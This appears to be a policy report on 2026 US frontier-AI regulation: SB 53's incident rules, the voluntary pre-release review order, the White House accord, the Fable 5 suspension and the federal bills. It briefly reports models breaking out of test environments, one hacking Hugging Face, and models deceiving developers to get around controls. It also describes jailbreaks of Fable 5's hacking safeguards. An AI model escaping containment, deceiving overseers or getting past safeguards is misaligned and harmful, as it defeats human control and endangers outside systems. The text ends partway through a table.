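SB 53's definition of an incident may let companies leave some dangerous model behavior unreported. A company must report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, nobody was hurt, so the company may have had no duty to tell California. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would have covered a model acting on its own in ways that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

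Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report have moved to organizations with a direct interest in its conclusions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, is at the California office that receives the incident reports. Carnegie discloses all three moves and notes that they came after the work on the report. The moves show that the pool of experts is small and that regulators and companies readily draw on the same people.

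*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills through June 2026 and found that states still disagreed on key definitions and scope.

### Industry pressure or immature tests?

In both states, the legislature voted for a release ban, and the governor then made the decisive change to disclosure. One explanation is industry pressure, and the other is doubt that anyone could test models well enough for a ban to work.

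Many people sincerely doubted that the tests were reliable. Even researchers who favored licensing had conceded in 2023 that robust tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. A ban based on unreliable tests will stop some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through, and a company cannot know in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. Disclosure does less damage when the tests are poor, and the published results may help improve them.

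But the companies were already using these tests to make their own release decisions. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic called its framework an effective way to manage risk and a reasonable burden, and also argued that the field was too young for the state to enforce standards. Anthropic therefore thought the tests were good enough to guide a release but not good enough for the government to require. These positions are compatible, because a company can correct a bad rule in weeks and a legislature may need years.

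The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic made the most detailed argument in these records that the science was immature, and it had both relevant expertise and a financial interest in the outcome. If the argument persuaded officials, the company influenced policy by informing them, and its argument may have been correct.

Immature testing can explain the loss of the release bans, but not the weakening of rules that do not depend on tests. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's annual audit and lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul's draft also lengthened New York's deadline, cut the fines and exempted developers with little revenue. Industry groups had pressed for the California model, which contains all these changes. The testing explanation is weakest in New York, where the industry's recorded requests match the result most closely.

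In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established. It said this might take as little as two to three years, and the two-year mark passed in August 2026.

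## The White House order on reviewing models before release

President Trump revoked the federal requirement to report test results on his first day back in office. In spring 2026 his administration began to draft its own rule, which Trump signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. The order lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models but does not require them to. Twelve days earlier, Trump had called off the signing of a nearly identical order, reportedly after a phone call from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI.

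The main reason for the change of course was Mythos, an Anthropic model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April a preview version found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first refused to release the model to the public.

### From a mandatory review to a voluntary one

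On May 4 the New York Times reported that officials were discussing an order on government review of new models before release. Tom's Hardware relayed the story in *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) and later mentioned an early draft that would have made the review compulsory. Nobody has published that draft, so it is unclear whether companies would have needed the government's approval or would only have had to submit their models. The Times report suggests the latter, because it said that a review would not necessarily block a release, as *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out.

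Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, seemed to want more. He suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". Drug companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug in America. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, tamped down these comments inside the administration.

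On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, it had also renegotiated its older agreements with other developers to match new instructions from the commerce secretary. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and more tests after release, but they give CAISI no power to hold a model back. Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. At the time, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were fighting over who would control model testing, Görgen notes, citing the Washington Post.

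By May 19, when White House staff began describing a draft order to the companies, the review was voluntary and would give the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some companies asked for 14 days instead, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) also lists the objections that a long window might keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, and that it was not obvious why the Treasury should have a leading role.

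Trump also faced pressure for stricter rules. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that days before the planned signing, Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing mandatory.

The ceremony was scheduled for the afternoon of May 21. The White House called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

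### The May draft and the signed order

Someone with knowledge of the negotiations leaked the draft, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The table compares the draft's section on frontier models with the signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | May draft | Signed order |
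|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models qualify | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| Clause against mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes, word for word |
| Commerce Department's part | The agencies consult the director of NIST | The agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

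The remaining differences are small points of wording. The law firm Arnold & Porter also found in *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) that the basic design survived.

Published accounts differ on when the order gained a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the clause as an addition to the signed version, but the leaked draft shows that it was already there in May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) cites an Axios source who credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with securing both the clause and the shorter window. The source could still be right about the clause if Sacks and Baasch secured it before the May draft. Görgen writes that officials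 had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing before the signing date, and that Sacks remained worried after the change.

The clause may not have mattered much legally. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the administration could not have set up a licensing system anyway without a statute authorizing it. Compulsory disclosure would have been easier to defend. Biden's 2023 order had based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

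So the only substantive change was to the review window. Both texts set a maximum number of days, so a developer could have taken part under the May version by handing over a model for just a week. The shorter limit matters only if officials would have pressed for the full period. Sacks evidently thought they would. He called the 30-day limit "a game changer" because it let developers comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

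Ninety days is a long time in this industry, where companies released six models in one recent three-month period. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who cite that figure, question whether CAISI has enough staff to review models at that rate. They still thought the security benefits of the May draft were worth the delay. Thirty days may be enough to measure how well a model can hack, but it is much less likely to be enough for banks and hospitals to fix the flaws the model finds.

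### Who talked Trump out of signing

Sacks had left his White House job in March but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing the Washington Post and Politico, reports that officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he had signaled he could accept it. Late on May 20 he began warning that the voluntary review could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it. The next morning he called Trump without telling anyone at the White House.

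The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, replied on X that this was false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. According to Tech Times, Semafor also reported calls from all three men between the night of May 20 and the next morning.

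OpenAI was on the other side. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft.

The evidence that Sacks influenced the decision is fairly strong. White House officials told reporters about his call, and the explanation Trump gave that morning matched Sacks's argument about China. But Trump had been making much the same argument against regulation since he took office, and one source told reporters that the president "just hates regulation". Politico also reported, and Gizmodo repeated, that several chief executives could not come to the ceremony and would have sent lower-level staff, which may have been another reason. Sacks may only have pushed Trump toward a decision he was already inclined to make.

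The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg consists of anonymous accounts and denials. The denials are specific about timing, so phone records could confirm or refute them, but none are public.

The White House most likely cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 to meet the industry's complaint. National security officials wanted 90 days, some companies wanted 14, and the White House changed almost nothing else when it reopened the text. Calling this capture would also require evidence that the public is less safe with 60 fewer days of access, and companies could have refused that access under either version.

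Sacks did not get a guarantee that the review would stay voluntary, which he had said was his main concern. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, made this point in the firm's note on the order. BGR (2026) called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry, but Cooksey thought Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump eventually signed practically the same document.

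### How the review works

Under the order, a review would go roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Government testers measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether it is over the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model.
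4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.
5. The developer releases the model when it chooses.

The threshold is a measured capability, unlike the computing thresholds in the EU and California, but it determines only which models the government reviews. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Even if the NSA found that a model was dangerously good at breaking into banks, the order would give the agency no power to stop the developer from releasing it.

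Hacking is the only danger the benchmark covers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* defends this choice by arguing that testers can tell fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a software flaw, whereas tests for help with biological weapons are more contested. The article concludes that a mandatory review for hacking would have been feasible, and that the administration made a political choice not to require one.

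The review may also apply to very few models. Sacks wrote on X that the participants in his discussions had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", like Mythos, and not each new version of an existing model.

The government may learn more than it used to about the models the order does cover. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier reviews had involved "a lot of hand holding", with companies explaining what they expected their models to do. The official said agencies now felt ready to test models themselves.

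Görgen objects to putting the NSA in charge. The Food and Drug Administration publishes its evaluations, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas an intelligence agency keeps its work secret by default and may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. But the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to get early access.

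CAISI, the civilian alternative, has lost some of its independence. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) reported in June that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings on leading models. By November, the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

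### Trusted partners and open models

The 30-day review ends when trusted partners get the model, as *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, although many news reports said it ended with public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have a model to themselves, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days or never get it.

Being a trusted partner could be valuable, since a bank that has the model early can repair its systems before attackers find the flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore worry that officials could use the selection to favor some companies over others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic already had such a conflict. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain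 risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The same Just Security article argues, in the manner of Stigler, that a voluntary partnership gives the large developers the government's legitimacy while keeping potential competitors out. OpenAI's behavior is consistent with this. On the day Trump signed the order, Altman endorsed it and OpenAI published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI. An executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single lab should be "making that decision unilaterally". But mandatory evaluations would bind OpenAI as well as its rivals.

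The review exempts open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This exemption does not fit this theory well, because large developers who wanted to burden their cheaper competitors would hardly have left these models out.

The exemption makes more sense as economic policy than as security policy. Open models were still less capable than the best American ones in August, so exempting them did little harm at first. But when an open model can hack as well as Mythos, defenders will get no early warning. A voluntary American review would probably not have covered the Chinese developers of open models in any case.

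### The secret framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details, and they finished on time, on August 1. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this on August 3 without describing the contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report summarized in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, but they had apparently not seen the final version. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three companies and Meta were still waiting for details on August 4, the day the White House was due to brief them.

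The White House decided to share the criteria for which models are covered, and the method for testing them, only with developers and researchers who needed this information. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified.

The government has a good reason to keep the test itself secret, because developers could train their models to get a particular result on it. That doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret too, since the government could disclose how it chooses trusted partners, or what it does with a model after 30 days, without revealing any test questions.

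In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this entrenched the biggest labs. The White House had said in August that it was working with many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it did not name the others.

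The harm to small companies is probably limited for now, since few are close to making a model like Mythos and the review exempts open models. A small company that does get close will be at a disadvantage because it will not know whether its model qualifies, how much time to set aside, or how to propose a trusted partner.

Outsiders also cannot check how the review is working. CBS News noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place.

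### Can a company refuse?

The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines a review. But in late July, Hess (2026) listed whether reviews were truly voluntary as an open question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

The doubt comes largely from what happened to Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign access to two of its models, and the company took both offline for more than two weeks (*White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, 2026). A government official then decided whether one of them, Mythos, was safe enough for people to use. Some companies and agencies got it back after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

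Executive Order 14409 neither gave Lutnick this power nor took it away. The clause against licensing restricts agencies only when they act under that section of the order, and another clause preserves any authority they have under other laws. A developer that refuses a review has to consider that the government might use that authority against its next model.

Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, for review and called the process "productive". This is weak evidence of pressure, because OpenAI had supported the order and government testers were already examining companies' unreleased models before it was issued. A case in which a company refused and then suffered for it would be stronger evidence. None is known, but so much of the process is secret that the public might not hear about one. The review remains voluntary in law, though the large developers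 have a strong reason to take part.

### The draft for a self-regulatory body

In August, administration officials circulated a draft order that instead called for a self-regulatory organization for the companies that make the most advanced models, according to two people who had seen it and were cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

In such an organization, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one called FINRA, which can fine its members and bar people from the business. An AI version with similar powers might have been able to hold back a model, but it would also have let the largest developers write the rules for everyone else. The powers included in the draft are not publicly known. The draft stalled within weeks, and too little is known to tell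 whether companies played a part.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page list of promises. Infosecurity Magazine names the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. By then, Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that its models had reached beyond a test environment.

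The accord describes four "layers" of control. On December 3 the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for putting the layers into practice, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
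| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

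The accord covers more dangers than the June order because its controls must also address biological and chemical threats and models that misbehave on their own. It also applies during training, when several of the 2026 incidents would have been easiest to prevent. Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step".

The accord created no legal duties. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line from the text that leaves open later legal requirements: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

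The outside audit is the newest of the four layers, as many companies already had internal controls. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord does not prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. As in Illinois, the auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strict enough.

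Musk and Zuckerberg both signed the accord, four months after news reports that they had helped to stop the May order. They may have found the accord easier to accept because it does not give the government access to their models. The incidents over the summer may also have changed their minds, or they may never have opposed the May order, as their denials imply.

A board committee that receives an alarming report could delay a release, but company boards could already do that before September, and the accord does not require them to. The White House also did not announce any penalty for missing the December and January deadlines. A company could miss them all, or ignore its auditor's findings, and still release its next model.

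## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary, his administration issued Anthropic an export-control directive. This forced the company to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, along with a less restricted version called Claude Mythos 5. Some organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

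### What testers found before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. These requests usually go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners, mainly companies that defend important software.

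Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, is very good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it produced a working attack in 88% of attempts on a simplified version of Firefox, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safety therefore depended heavily on the classifiers.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but several outside groups also took part:

- The UK AI Security Institute had the model attack simulated computer networks. It judged that the model could attack a small company's poorly secured network once it had got inside.
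- The institute also attacked Fable 5's safeguards. Within hours its testers had a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.
- Outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards, according to Anthropic. They did not find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks.
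- The US government and private organizations also tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The British findings appear in Anthropic's document, but in the institute's words. The evidence for the American government's role comes from Anthropic and people close to it, whose accounts differ. One source told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another told Axios only that officials had received several notices of the release and had not objected.

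Anthropic made the release decision. It placed the model in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking. It was less confident about biology. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The government's intervention three days later was about hacking.

### Amazon's warning

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI models.

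Amazon researchers found a way past one of Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe what happened next in *The week that changed AI*, citing two people familiar with Amazon. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' models also raised concerns about hacking.

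Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Fortune (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

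Amazon's warning almost certainly influenced the government, which acted within about a day. There is much less evidence that Amazon wanted a suspension. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so taking its best models offline threatened the value of Amazon's stake. However, Amazon could also gain from the success of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's Bedrock platform was one of the ways to access OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Still, no published account describes Jassy asking for export controls, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected them.

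Officials also had older worries. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

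### The export-control letter

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m.

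Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license. Anthropic would need one before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing technology with them as an export. Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

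Through the letter, the government used an export law to control the model's release. In terms of the four policy options, it first used a power to halt and then required a license. An export-control expert told Reuters that this was the first time the Commerce Department had used this particular power.

The export controls may not have been lawful. Experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access, and Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet without receiving a copy. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The controls may also raise a free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that the later easing of the controls did little to settle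 whether they were the right tool.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence it had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria.

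Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn. But his letter to Anthropic did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported. The public learned of the letter through the press.

Officials gave a fuller explanation anonymously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness". If these accounts are right, the government was judging Anthropic's response to the warning as well as the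 model.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all did so. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

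Only Anthropic reported these test results. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report and that AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new. But officials could still have worried that a safeguard that failed on a minor task might also fail on a dangerous one, giving attackers access to a model far better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass worked only on requests within that margin.

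The British institute's finding was arguably more worrying than Amazon's, because its testers got answers to questions about offensive hacking. Anthropic published that finding on the day of the release, but there is no sign that it prompted the government to act. Perhaps officials did not notice it, or perhaps they took a warning from Amazon's chief executive more seriously than a passage in a technical document.

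Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for both the 99% figure and CAISI's assessment. CAISI could have confirmed or corrected Anthropic's account of its assessment by publishing its results, but officials had reportedly told it earlier that month to stop publishing its model evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also notes. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards on the model that the government stopped.

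### What would have counted as passing?

The government never published a passing standard. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no company can build such safeguards, and red-teaming could not prove that one had. Anthropic argued that suspending models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

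Officials did not apply such a rule to the whole industry. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This suggests that officials first consider whether a model is at least as good at hacking as Mythos and, if it is, whether its safeguards satisfy them. The hacking threshold is fairly clear, but nobody has explained what safeguards would be enough.

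The models' return is also hard to explain by a single standard. On June 26, Lutnick allowed an approved list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak of Fable 5 is unlikely to have been the main concern about it. The government was controlling who could use it. In his letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

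Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In a post on X quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say what the analysis had found.

Anthropic made several promises as it negotiated the models' return. It would give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

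1. How much it adds to what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little work an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily an attacker can find it.

Based on Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first of these. A scale like this could have made the June decision more predictable. But if the government adopts it, companies will have helped write the standard for stopping their own models.

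In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported the government having the power to stop a release under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". This went further than its position on SB 1047 in 2024, when it objected to injunctions before any harm occurred.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

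OpenAI agreed, though it had planned a general release. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, and that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search for universal jailbreaks.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
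| How it acted | Export-control order backed by civil and criminal penalties | Request |
| Published passing standard | None | None |
| First limited access | June 26: Mythos 5, for roughly 100 companies and agencies | June 26: about 20 organizations |
| General access | July 1: Fable 5 only | July 9 |
| What the company changed | A new classifier and promises of closer cooperation | "Many changes", which Altman did not describe |

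The request to OpenAI is evidence against seeing the June 12 order as a continuation of the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House and still had to limit its model. The feud may help explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request. But OpenAI had also been working with officials on the release since before the suspension, and a company can delay a launch more easily than it can withdraw a product.

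Quartz reported that Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". He objected to this more than to the testing. In a post quoted by SmarterX, he called a required preview period for extra red-teaming "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

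Choosing which customers get access can make a release safer, but it also gives officials power over businesses. The selection of trusted partners under the June order gives them this power too. SmarterX's Roetzer warned that officials who control access and timing could use what they know for private financial gain.

The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public got it two days later. The government's request had no legal force that anyone has identified, but OpenAI waited for permission. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman described the talks as collaborative and supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". Altman did not describe the changes OpenAI made, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made the model safer.

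## The federal bills of 2026

When officials held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, they had no statute written for the purpose and no published standard to apply. Members of Congress spent the rest of the year trying to write both. By early December there were three serious bills, an unfinished Senate draft, and a draft that Anthropic had written and circulated privately, but none had become law.

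### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who outlined a licensing law in 2023, had already introduced a mandatory testing bill in 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit any system above a computing threshold for testing before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. ObjectSecurity adds that some tests could be classified, and that a developer who released a model without meeting its obligations would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

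The ban depends on whether the developer cooperates with the program, not on test scores, so a model could do badly in the tests and still go on sale. The senators meant the program to produce evidence for stricter rules. The U.S. Senate text calls for a later plan that would use the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. The opening statement of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) also names civil liberties and healthy labor markets among the things AI could endanger.

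Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then other members had started on more detailed designs.

### The FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its reported budget, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. On July 23 they introduced the draft's core rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

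The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below. The thresholds and duties come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
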